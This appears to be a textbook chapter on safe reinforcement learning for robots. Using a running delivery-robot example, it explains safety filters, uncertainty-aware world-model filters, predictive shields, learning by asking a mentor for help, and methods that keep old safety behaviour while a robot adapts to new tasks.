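An alarm about the glass panel prevents damage only if the robot then does something safe. A *safety filter* automates that response by checking each action the policy proposes and replacing any it classifies as unsafe before the robot carries it out. The shield for diabetes patients was one kind of filter. A filter needs only the current state and the proposed action, so it can work with policies trained by many methods.

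### How a filter decides

A typical filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to and checks whether the robot could stay safe from there. If so, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from a *fallback policy*, a policy built or trained only for safety.

Checking only whether the next state is harmful can catch danger too late. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 m/s towards the top of a staircase and can brake at 0.5 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 0.8 m from the edge, no harm has happened yet, but the robot can no longer avoid falling. The blocking classifier of Kenton and colleagues had this weakness.

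Filters therefore use two functions. The *margin* ℓ(s) is positive in harmless states and negative in failure states. Here it is the distance to the edge. The *safety value* V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from s, if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the next state. The value is the present margin or the best value the robot can still reach, whichever is smaller. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so later successes can make up for an accident. Taking the minimum rules that out. Control engineers call this kind of calculation *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*.

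The filter allows action a if V(f(s, a)) is above a small threshold δ. At 1.4 m from the edge, the robot's safety value is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. If the policy proposes another half-second at full speed, which would leave the robot 0.9 m from the edge with a value of −0.1, the filter brakes instead, and the robot stops 0.4 m short of the stairs. At 2 m from the edge, the same proposal would lead to a value of 0.5, and the filter would allow it.

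### Learning under a filter when the states are fixed

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter does not make the agent worse at its task in the long run. Many researchers expect it to, because the filter restricts exploration or because the agent keeps proposing actions that the filter overrides. In the paper's setting, the agent must avoid failure states with probability one. The *safe set* is the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the agent forever without failure. A *perfect* filter changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the safe set, and the replacement action never does.

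The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment and makes three claims:

- The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of a standard type also converges with the filter in place.
- If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best policy that never fails.

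With a perfect filter, the best filtered return equals the best safe return. The filter doesn't change a policy that is already safe, so the best filtered return is at least as high. It can't be higher, because the agent carries out only safe actions, even when it proposes unsafe ones.

The proof assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that the dynamics and rewards don't change, and that a perfect filter exists. It also compares the agent only with policies that have no risk. If hitting a puddle counts as a failure, a perfect filter never lets the delivery robot take the short route, so the robot earns 2 per trip instead of the 4 that a budget of 0.05 allows. A designer might therefore use the filter only to prevent catastrophes and limit puddle hits with a budget.

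Training with the filter also does little to make the policy cautious, because an unsafe proposal earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it. Oh and colleagues therefore advise designers to deploy the policy with the same filter. If the filter makes a mistake in a new state, the policy may not correct it.

They tested two filters on a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. In one task the car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. Calculating V exactly becomes impractical above about six continuous state variables, and the benchmark has more than 40, so they trained a neural network to approximate V, along with a fallback policy. The *value-based* filter relied on the network's estimate. The *rollout-based* filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated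 car reached a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. The value-based filter allowed some violations because of errors in the network, but fewer than CPO or the ordinary algorithm SAC. Both filtered agents ended with returns at least as high as the unfiltered agents. On the circling task, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned fastest, plausibly because it spent no practice on crashes.

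The rollout-based filter did better because it checked a complete escape route each time instead of relying on an estimate. But it depends on an accurate simulation, and the walls and pillars in these tests never moved. If the simulator doesn't model glass, the filter would treat the delivery robot's corridor as empty and could approve an escape route that glass blocks.

### When the model predicts its way out of danger

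A robot that works from camera images usually has no exact simulator, so its designers may train a *world model* on recorded experience. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The designers can then train the safety value and the fallback policy entirely on predicted experience.

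*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a safety filter can allow an unsafe action near unfamiliar states. A simulated car had to avoid two danger zones, but the training data never included a car entering one of them. When the world model was used to predict the result of steering into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map, because the model had learned to produce familiar scenes. A filter that relies on these predictions gives the manoeuvre a high safety value and allows it.

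Testing whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't catch the error, because it does look familiar. The unfamiliar part is the step from the current state and action to the next state. Seo and colleagues' method, called UNISafe, measures uncertainty about that step:

1. Train the world model on recorded trajectories, and train a classifier on the recorded failures to supply the margin ℓ(z).
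2. Train five or ten separate networks to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs an average and a spread.
3. Combine their predictions into one distribution. The uncertainty u is the entropy of this distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.
4. Use conformal calibration on familiar trajectories to set a threshold ε for u.
5. Add u to the state and count every step with u above ε as a failure. The margin becomes min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }, where κ is a positive constant.
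6. Train the safety value and the fallback policy with this new margin.

The subtraction in step 3 separates epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the world. Suppose a block may fall left or right. If every network gives each direction a probability of one half, the combined prediction has the same entropy as each separate one, so u is zero. If half the networks give left a probability of one and the other half give right a probability of one, the combined prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and each separate one has an entropy of zero, so u is 0.69.

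UNISafe can act before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state because its safety value accounts for future states, whereas a typical detector raises an alarm only once the robot is there. This should help in places like the strip of floor beside the stairwell, which the delivery robot avoided throughout training. The networks have no data about driving there, so their predictions would probably disagree, and the filter would turn the robot back while it was still on familiar floor. UNISafe in effect forbids unfamiliar places, including harmless ones.

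### A danger zone missing from the data

Seo and colleagues first tested how well the filter could detect a danger it had no examples of. A simulated car drove at constant speed and could turn left, turn right or go straight. The danger zones were strips along two sides of the map, and none of the 1,000 recorded drives entered them. Because the car's exact dynamics were known, the researchers could compute the true safety value of every state and compare it with the filter's classification. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states classified correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

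| Measure of unfamiliarity | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's uncertainty u | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Variance of the networks' average predictions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Density of state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Largest spread predicted by any network | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Density of the predicted state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

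Density of the predicted state alone misclassified 44% of the unsafe states as safe, as one would expect if the model predicts familiar scenes in place of dangerous outcomes. The three best measures were close in accuracy but differed more in complete drives. UNISafe kept the car safe in 96.7% of drives, compared with 93.8% for the variance and 76.9% for the density of state and action. The threshold mattered as much as the measure. Raising it by 0.3 reduced UNISafe's balanced accuracy to 0.71, because the filter then detected only 43% of the unsafe states.

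In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data consisted of 1,000 careful drives that stayed clear of it and 50 random ones, some of which hit it. From 181 difficult starting states, in which the car was safe but faced the obstacle, UNISafe avoided a collision 82% of the time. A filter built on the same kind of world model, but without the uncertainty term, did so 63% of the time. Over roughly 10,000 starting states, the figures were 97% and 98%, so the overall average does not show the improvement.

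The advantage disappeared with 500 random drives instead of 50, when both filters had a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Seo and colleagues also used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map, where driving was safe but unfamiliar. A deployed robot would rarely have that information.

### Blocks and Jenga towers

The next experiment used a simulated robot arm with two cameras. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 3,000 recorded attempts and tested each on 1,000 starting positions.

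| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The variance version failed 2 percentage points less often than standard UNISafe but timed out in 28% of runs instead of 8%. It doesn't separate uncertainty caused by missing training data from randomness, so it can stop the arm when a block wobbles in a way the training data contained. If a timeout counts as a loss of 1, the variance version is preferable only when a failure counts as a loss of more than 10. Its lower failure rate is also uncertain, because the difference is only about one standard error if the two sets of 1,000 runs are independent.

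Examples of known failures also helped. A filter trained only on successful attempts had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, and it still had a failure rate of 28%.

With a different task policy, trained to imitate successful attempts, failures rose from 44% without a filter to 51% with the plain filter. With UNISafe, failures fell to 15%, but 28% of runs timed out.

Subtracting uncertainty from the reward worked much worse than overriding actions. Seo and colleagues trained a policy on the recorded data with 0.5u subtracted from the reward at each step. It failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe to the same policy lowered the failure rates to 26% and 36%. They report results for only one penalty weight, so a larger weight might have narrowed the gap.

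The next test used a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower and place them on top. The training data contained 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. With a person steering the arm, UNISafe allowed careful tilting and pulling but corrected erratic movements. When 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower were replayed, it fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the plain filter.

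The gap is much larger than in the simulation, but the test was easier in one respect. Every sequence was known to end in a collapse, and the failure rate doesn't depend on whether the arm extracts the block, so a filter that froze the arm at the start might have scored just as well. The tower's layout was also the same throughout. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't work reliably on an entirely different tower, although it can detect that the tower is unfamiliar.

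### What low uncertainty can hide

UNISafe assumes the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation. A builder who sets a glass panel in front of the moving robot breaks the second assumption. Calibrating the threshold doesn't limit the probability of an accident. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong even where the data are plentiful and the networks agree.

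Cao and Bansal (2026) deliberately produced that situation in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on ordinary driving, then changed the dynamics by adding a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had learned the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The delivery robot has the same problem if floor polish halves its braking to 0.25 m/s². It then needs 2 m to stop, but a filter that checks every half-second still allows full speed until the robot is 1.5 m from the stairs.

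Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the prediction errors the robot has already observed. After each step, it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new camera image. It then takes the lowest safety value among all latent states within some radius of the next prediction. The radius grows when recent errors have been large. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

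Cao and Bansal also compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the model's time step or delayed the camera images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Their own filter had the highest success rate. On a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin, both filters prevented many failures when the tomato was jerked out of its dustpan. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the next-best filter.

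Their theorem is much weaker than these results. It bounds the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it doesn't bound accidents. With the settings from the simulated arm, the bound is 30% plus 17/T for an episode of T steps, or 47% at 100 steps. Cao and Bansal also describe the filter as reactive. It can respond to a slippery floor after the first surprising movement but, like the adaptive shield, gives no warning of glass that its model leaves out.

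Disagreement and prediction error can help an engineer find the cause of an accident. Low disagreement with large prediction errors beforehand suggests that the dynamics changed. If both were low until impact, the encoder probably left out the object involved.

UNISafe averages over randomness, although a single bad outcome may be enough to cause a failure. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The paper's method, LUCID, plans for the worst plausible next state. It searches among predictions close to the world model's own and excludes those that an out-of-distribution detector rejects. Without this exclusion, the search could produce a physically impossible accident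 for almost any action, and the robot would not move. On a real robot arm, LUCID lowered the failure rate under a safety filter from 44% to 13%.

A filter may also refuse many safe actions because the encoder discards information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. If the encoder gives a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent state, the filter must make the same decision in both. To measure this effect, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells and defines the *overlap* as the share of safe recorded steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all the steps in these mixed cells to stop every recorded unsafe step. If 150 of 1,000 safe steps are in mixed cells, it must refuse at least 15% of the safe steps.

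Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a simulated navigation task. The first added a safety classifier to a finished world model, the second trained the world model itself on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. For the delivery robot, such an encoder might keep the reflections that the planner's encoder discards, if the camera records them and the labelled data include accidents with glass.

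### Finding another route

When a filter blocks an action, the choice of replacement determines whether the robot can still finish its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small grids based on the 2017 gridworlds. They trained an agent with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns Q-values from both real steps and steps simulated with a model. They then placed new obstacles across its usual route. Their shield works as follows:

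1. Check whether the agent's own choices stay safe for the next N steps. If they do, follow them.
2. If not, make a temporary copy of the Q-values for all states within N + 1 steps.
3. Simulate moves among these states, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one, and update the copy with the results.
4. Choose the best action according to the copy, or occasionally a random one, and check it again before moving.

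The agent without a shield ran into the new obstacles. A simpler shield prevented the collision, but its only fallback was to stop, so the agent then stood still indefinitely. With N = 0, the new shield kept the agent safe but let it get stuck in a loop. With N = 1, the agent found a way round that was on average 6.2% longer than the best route. With N = 2, the excess fell to 4.6%, but computing time per step rose by about half.

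In another grid, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third step. The agent that could only stop did best, because it waited at the gate and then went straight through. The predictive shield's routes were about 5% longer. Jin and colleagues point out that this result depends on when the gate opens, since an agent that only waits does badly if the gate stays shut for long.

The agent provably never breaks a safety rule if it starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, because the last check blocks every unsafe move. But the method assumes that someone has supplied a correct safety check for the new layout, so the blocked cells are already encoded in the shield. The experiment therefore shows only how a robot can replan around a glass panel it has already recognised. Moving obstacles make planning harder because one that moves at most one cell per step could be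 in any of 25 cells after three steps, and the grids had only 36 or 49 cells.

### When stopping or retreating is unsafe

Stopping is a good fallback only if the robot can remain stopped without harm. Mootz and colleagues require the fallback to bring the system, within a fixed number of steps and without a failure on the way, to a set of states that contains no failures and that the fallback never leaves. A stationary car among fixed pillars meets this condition. The delivery robot may not meet it if it stops on a ramp and rolls back, or stops in front of someone pushing a heavy trolley. If it stops in a fire exit, it may block people trying to leave. The filter will treat the exit as a safe place to stop unless the designer has listed a blocked exit as a failure.

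Objects can also keep moving after the robot stops. In the block experiment, a block that had begun to tip could fall under its own momentum, so the arm had to steady it instead of freezing. Retreating is also risky, because the space behind the robot may no longer be clear, and a robot without a rear camera can't check. One remedy is to choose a fallback resting place for each part of the building, such as the landing at the bottom of the ramp. The filter would then allow the robot onto the ramp only if it could drive safely to the landing.

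None of this helps much once the robot is already in an unfamiliar state. If every available step has an uncertainty above the threshold, the fallback policy has only unreliable predictions to choose from, and Seo and colleagues warn that it may act at random or make the situation worse. They therefore propose that the robot halt and request human help when the filter rejects an action and the fallback action is also too uncertain. In the Jenga task, the arm kept working when they changed the colour of the target block, because the uncertainty stayed low, but it halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

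The rule doesn't test whether halting is safe. This matters more for a robot that needs a metre to stop than for an arm bolted to a table. At 1 m/s, the delivery robot will hit the glass panel if the uncertainty first rises when the panel is less than a metre away. If the robot stops in time but in a fire exit, it will block the exit until somebody moves it.

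## Asking for help and learning from the new state

Suppose the delivery robot has stopped safely in front of the glass panel. Reinforcement learning would normally have it try driving on to see what happens, but one trial would break the panel. Turning back isn't always right either, because as far as the robot knows, the panel could be a plastic curtain with a patient waiting for medicine behind it. The robot can't safely get the information it needs on its own, so one solution is to let it ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted system that can tell it what to do in the current state.

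### Why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no evidence about which is which. If a coin toss decides which action is which, every learning algorithm has a 50% chance of ending up in the bad state, which it can never leave.

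Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some results assume that the agent is returned to a starting state at regular intervals, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to judge the agent only by the choices still open to it, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad performs perfectly by this standard. Researchers working on CMDPs more often give the agent knowledge in advance, such as the safe starting policy that sampling-based safe exploration needs.

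Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show the danger of unlimited exploration for *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any environment with computable probabilities, such an agent's expected reward approaches the maximum still available from its current position. To achieve this in every such environment, the agent must keep trying everything. If each round of exploration carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 459 rounds is below 1%.

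Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability one, any given event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that no strategy in the environment earns almost the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

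Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It keeps a probability for each possible model of the world and estimates how much those probabilities would shift if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of handing over goes to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor. In a simple environment with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. However, tracking so many world models is impractical in complex environments, and because the guarantee holds only in the limit, it doesn't indicate how long the agent will need help.

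### Using advice in similar states

Plaut and colleagues rely on a distance between states instead of probabilities over world models. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) for the probability that the agent avoids a catastrophe at this step if it takes action a there. Their central assumption, *local generalization*, is that for some constant L,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

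for all states s and s′, where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between them. The agent is in state s in both terms on the left. In the first it does what the mentor would do there, and in the second it follows the mentor's advice for s′. The assumption limits how much safety the agent can lose by using advice for a slightly different state.

Suppose the mentor told the delivery robot to brake 2 m from a panel, and the robot is now 1.9 m from one. If L is 0.2 per metre, braking is at most 0.02 less likely to avoid a catastrophe than whatever the mentor would do now. The robot doesn't need the value of L, but it has to measure how far its current state is from earlier ones.

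It decides when to ask as follows:

1. A learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's answers so far.
2. Among the stored states in which the mentor chose that same action, the agent finds the nearest.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, or there is none, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the state with the answer.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.
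5. At randomly chosen steps, the agent also asks for an answer to train the learning algorithm.

Step 2 has to compare the current state only with stored states where the mentor advised the proposed action. Suppose the mentor said "brake" near a panel, and 2 cm farther along the learning algorithm proposes "drive on". The nearest stored state is very close, but the mentor gave the opposite advice there. The nearest state with the advice "drive on" may be in a clear corridor, far away by any sensible measure, so the robot asks the mentor.

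### Why the agent does almost as well as its mentor

The main theorem of Plaut and colleagues concerns *regret*, the difference in expected total reward between the mentor and the agent when both start in the same state and then go their own ways. If the mentor reaches Heaven while the agent ends up in Hell, the agent loses reward at every remaining step. Over T steps, with n numbers describing each state, both the regret and the expected number of questions grow no faster than about

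T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is below 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as T grows.

The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. For two actions, the *VC dimension* of this class is the largest number of states to which its policies can assign every possible combination of actions. If the VC dimension is finite and the states don't concentrate too heavily in a few places, an agent with k random checks disagrees with the mentor on about T/k of its T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

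The agent acts alone only if the mentor recommended the same action in a state within ε of the current one. By local generalization, that action is at most Lε less safe than the mentor's. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of times the agent's action differs from the mentor's.

The proof applies the same bound to the chance that the agent's actions take it somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Each such departure can reduce the total reward by at most one unit per remaining step, so an added risk of R gives a regret of at most (T + 1)R.

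The table gives the size of each term for a million steps, using the threshold and number of random checks that Plaut and colleagues choose. It sets L and all other constants to 1 and ignores logarithms, so the figures illustrate the bounds but don't predict how a particular robot would behave.

| Numbers describing a state | Threshold ε | Random checks | Questions in unfamiliar states | Disagreements | Added risk |
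|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 285,000 | 2 | 0.53 |

With one number, the agent asks for help on about 3% of steps. With ten, it may ask on 82% of them, and the bound on its added risk is still above one half.

The agent learns only from the mentor's actions and never observes the risk itself, so its behaviour satisfies the theorem's safety bound for every risk function that fits the local-generalization assumption, including those for hazards that nobody listed. For example, nobody has to assign a penalty to breaking the glass panel, provided that the mentor knows to avoid it.

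### What happens without the assumptions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that having a mentor isn't enough on its own to avoid catastrophe. They measure an agent by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, the product of its chances at each step. This standard is demanding because an agent with a 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance overall.

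An example shows why the agent needs local generalization. Suppose the possible states are divided into 10,000 sections, and the mentor brakes in one secret section but drives on in all the others. Any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, so the agent can't stay safe by braking everywhere. When the agent asks in one section and is told to drive on, it learns only that the secret section is elsewhere. If it asks in 1,000 different sections, it has a 90% chance of missing the secret one. Over a million steps at random positions, it would then enter that section about 100 times without knowing that it has to brake. With longer runs and more sections, the chance of a catastrophe approaches 100% for any agent if the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero.

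The mentor's policy in this example is simple, since it brakes in one interval only. The problem is difficult because risk jumps abruptly between neighbouring states. Local generalization rules out such jumps, but it isn't enough by itself either. Suppose the right action in each of the 10,000 sections depends on a separate coin toss, and a wrong action adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, or 1 in 40,000 on average. After asking in 1,000 sections, the agent still guesses wrongly on about 45% of steps. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is never in danger. The positive theorem therefore also requires a class of policies simple enough to learn.

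### The number of questions

The exponent in the theorem reflects how many questions it takes to cover a space of states. Suppose each state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the agent asks whenever a state is more than 0.1 from every state it has already asked about. The states it asks about are then all more than 0.1 apart, so it asks at most 10 times. If each state is instead described by ten such numbers, and the distance between two states is the largest difference between corresponding numbers, the agent may ask up to 10¹⁰ times, which would take a mentor about 317 years at one answer per second.

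The full algorithm can ask for help even more often, because it compares a state only with earlier states where the mentor chose the proposed action. With two actions, the limit on the number of questions needed to cover the space doubles. Wrong proposals and random checks add more questions.

In one dimension (n = 1), the exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) is 3/4, and in ten it is 21/22, or about 0.95. If the number of questions grows at the bound's rate, the agent needs 16 times as many steps to halve the share of steps on which it asks a question in one dimension, and about 4.2 million times as many in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely below T when n is large.

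Raising the distance threshold to 0.5 cuts the maximum number of questions in ten dimensions from 10¹⁰ to 1,024, but each piece of advice then has to cover states up to five times as far away, so the possible loss of safety is also five times as large. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent an initial set of recorded data, which their version lacks, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space. The delivery robot could start with its records of clear corridors and save its questions for panels and ladders. The worst case also assumes that the robot visits every part of the space, and few robots do.

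### Conditions for asking in practice

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires perfect measurements of distance. They compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. If the robot's state doesn't record glass, a corridor with a glass panel is at distance zero from a clear one. Local generalization would then require "drive on" to be exactly as safe in both, which is false, so the theorem doesn't apply. The robot finds a stored state with the same advice and drives into the panel without asking.

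A distance can also be too sensitive or change too smoothly. If it includes the brightness of the lamps, the robot may ask about the same corridor again every evening. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example in which the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray might jump at a size of 3 mm. A distance based on size alone would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same. A better encoding would place them far apart, but to design it, somebody has to know about the jump or find it in data.

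The theorem compares the robot only with its mentor, so the mentor's mistakes limit the robot's safety. A person who watches through the robot's camera may overlook the glass too. The algorithm would then store "drive on" for that state and follow the same advice in similar ones. The theorem also assumes that the mentor has a fixed policy, but two people on different shifts may answer differently. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

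Mentors also have limited time. At the detection rates used earlier, with 67 alarms per 1,000 trips, the robot would ask for help about 13 times a day. If each answer takes three minutes, mentors would spend about 40 minutes a day answering, mostly on false alarms. A supervisor should check whether mentors start to approve everything within a second or two. One way to check is to mix in a few staged scenes with known right answers.

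In the theorem, the state doesn't change while the mentor answers, but the delivery robot keeps moving. It travels at 1 m/s and needs 1 m to stop, so if it notices the panel from 5 m away, it has 4 seconds before it must brake. If the answer takes longer, the robot needs a fallback policy that can keep it somewhere safe. In CoinRun, the most accurate warnings came too late for advice to help. A robot that can't wait safely has to ask before it enters the ramp or the fire exit.

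### Updating the policy without losing old safety

After the robot has received enough answers about glass, the designer may want it to handle the panels without asking for help. Training its neural network on the new scenes changes parameters that also make it brake at the stairs, so it may stop braking there as it learns to handle glass.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, present a method that prevents this under certain conditions. It keeps the policy safe on the old task however long the robot trains on the new one:

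1. List every state of the old task in which at least one action could lead directly to an unsafe state. The designer can supply a rule for this, such as "moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe".
2. Calculate how far each parameter of the trained network can move up or down with *every* network in the resulting range still choosing a safe action in all the listed states.
3. Train on the new task with an ordinary algorithm. After each update, move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

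Suppose the robot brakes at the stairs whenever one of its parameters is at least 0.3, and training set that parameter to 0.8. With the other parameters fixed, the method could let this one vary between 0.3 and 1.3. If training on glass panels pushes it to 0.1, step 3 moves it back to 0.3.

A real network has too many parameters to test every combination of their values. The method therefore passes a lower and an upper limit for each parameter through the network, which gives limits on the outputs. It then checks that the total probability of the safe actions stays above M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With three safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold is 0.75. If the total is above 0.75, the unsafe action has a probability below 0.25 and at least one safe action has a probability above 0.25, so the most probable action is safe.

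Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes, whose positions differed between the old and new tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, whose positions also changed between tasks. They compared SafeAdapt with methods including unrestricted training and *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task but doesn't forbid them. The results are averages over ten training runs.

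| World and method | Old task: dangerous states handled safely | Old task: safe episodes | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

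In Frozen Lake, the unrestricted agent still chose safely in 88% of the dangerous states, but only 10% of its episodes were safe because its usual route passed through a state where it now chose wrongly. In Poisoned Apple, all episodes on the old task were safe for every method, even though two methods no longer acted safely in some states. Rerunning the old test would have missed this loss, which could matter if the agent later started from somewhere else. On larger Frozen Lake maps, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task, though its performance on the new task dropped modestly at 8 by 8 cells.

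The guarantee covers only the old task. It would keep the delivery robot away from the stairs but wouldn't stop it from breaking panels while it learns about them, so that part of the training should take place in a simulator or under a mentor's supervision. The permitted range may also contain no policy that does the new task well, in which case Anisimov and colleagues' method leaves the robot safe on the old task but poor at the new one.

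SafeAdapt's other conditions are also strict. It needs a finite list of states, each with at least one safe action. The robot has no safe action when it is moving at full speed 0.8 m from the stairs, so the designer would have to mark that state itself as unsafe. The robot must also always take its most probable action, so it cannot use the coin toss to choose between the two routes. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state, so SafeAdapt, like a perfect safety filter, suits a few absolute rules better than a limit on average cost.

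### Learning from the catastrophe itself

An earlier method blocks an action only after it has caused an accident. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, stored each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and blocked the agent from repeating it. They added the table to PPO and called the result ShieldPPO. Several agents can share one table, so after one car in a fleet has an accident, every car is blocked from taking the same action in the same state.

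In the LavaGrid experiments on ShieldPPO, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 94% of episodes had no lava, and the rest had lava in varying places. Instead of the lava, the agent saw a code for the current arrangement, so that experience with one arrangement wouldn't carry over to another. ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably learned the best policy with a single agent, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other algorithm, including CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm had lower accident rates than ShieldPPO, but only because they learned to hardly move. With ten agents, sharing one table led to the best policy about ten times faster than keeping separate tables.

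The method requires a finite set of states, enough memory for the table and immediate knowledge of which action caused the accident. The last requirement is hard to meet because, as in CoinRun, the mistake may come several steps before the accident. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding the cause afterwards, with a simulator or with experts like those who investigate aviation accidents.

Never repeating a mistake also gives limited protection, because the table treats similar mistakes as different. Suppose the delivery robot's corridor has 50 tiles, and it can approach a panel on any of them from four directions. The table counts these as 200 different mistakes, so the robot could break 200 panels without repeating one. If the state includes exact position and speed, the robot practically never returns to the same state, so the table almost never helps. A learned classifier could recognise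 similar cases, but it could also stop flagging an earlier mistake and let the robot repeat it. Because the table records a mistake only after it happens, it can't prevent the first instance, which is already unacceptable if the harm is irreversible.

### Choosing between stopping, asking and adapting

A robot can combine these responses by stopping at the panel, asking what to do, and saving the answer for later training. The responses differ in what they require and what risk they leave.

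| Response | Delay | Human effort | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or turn back | The delivery is late or fails | Someone may have to fetch the robot | The stopping place is unsafe |
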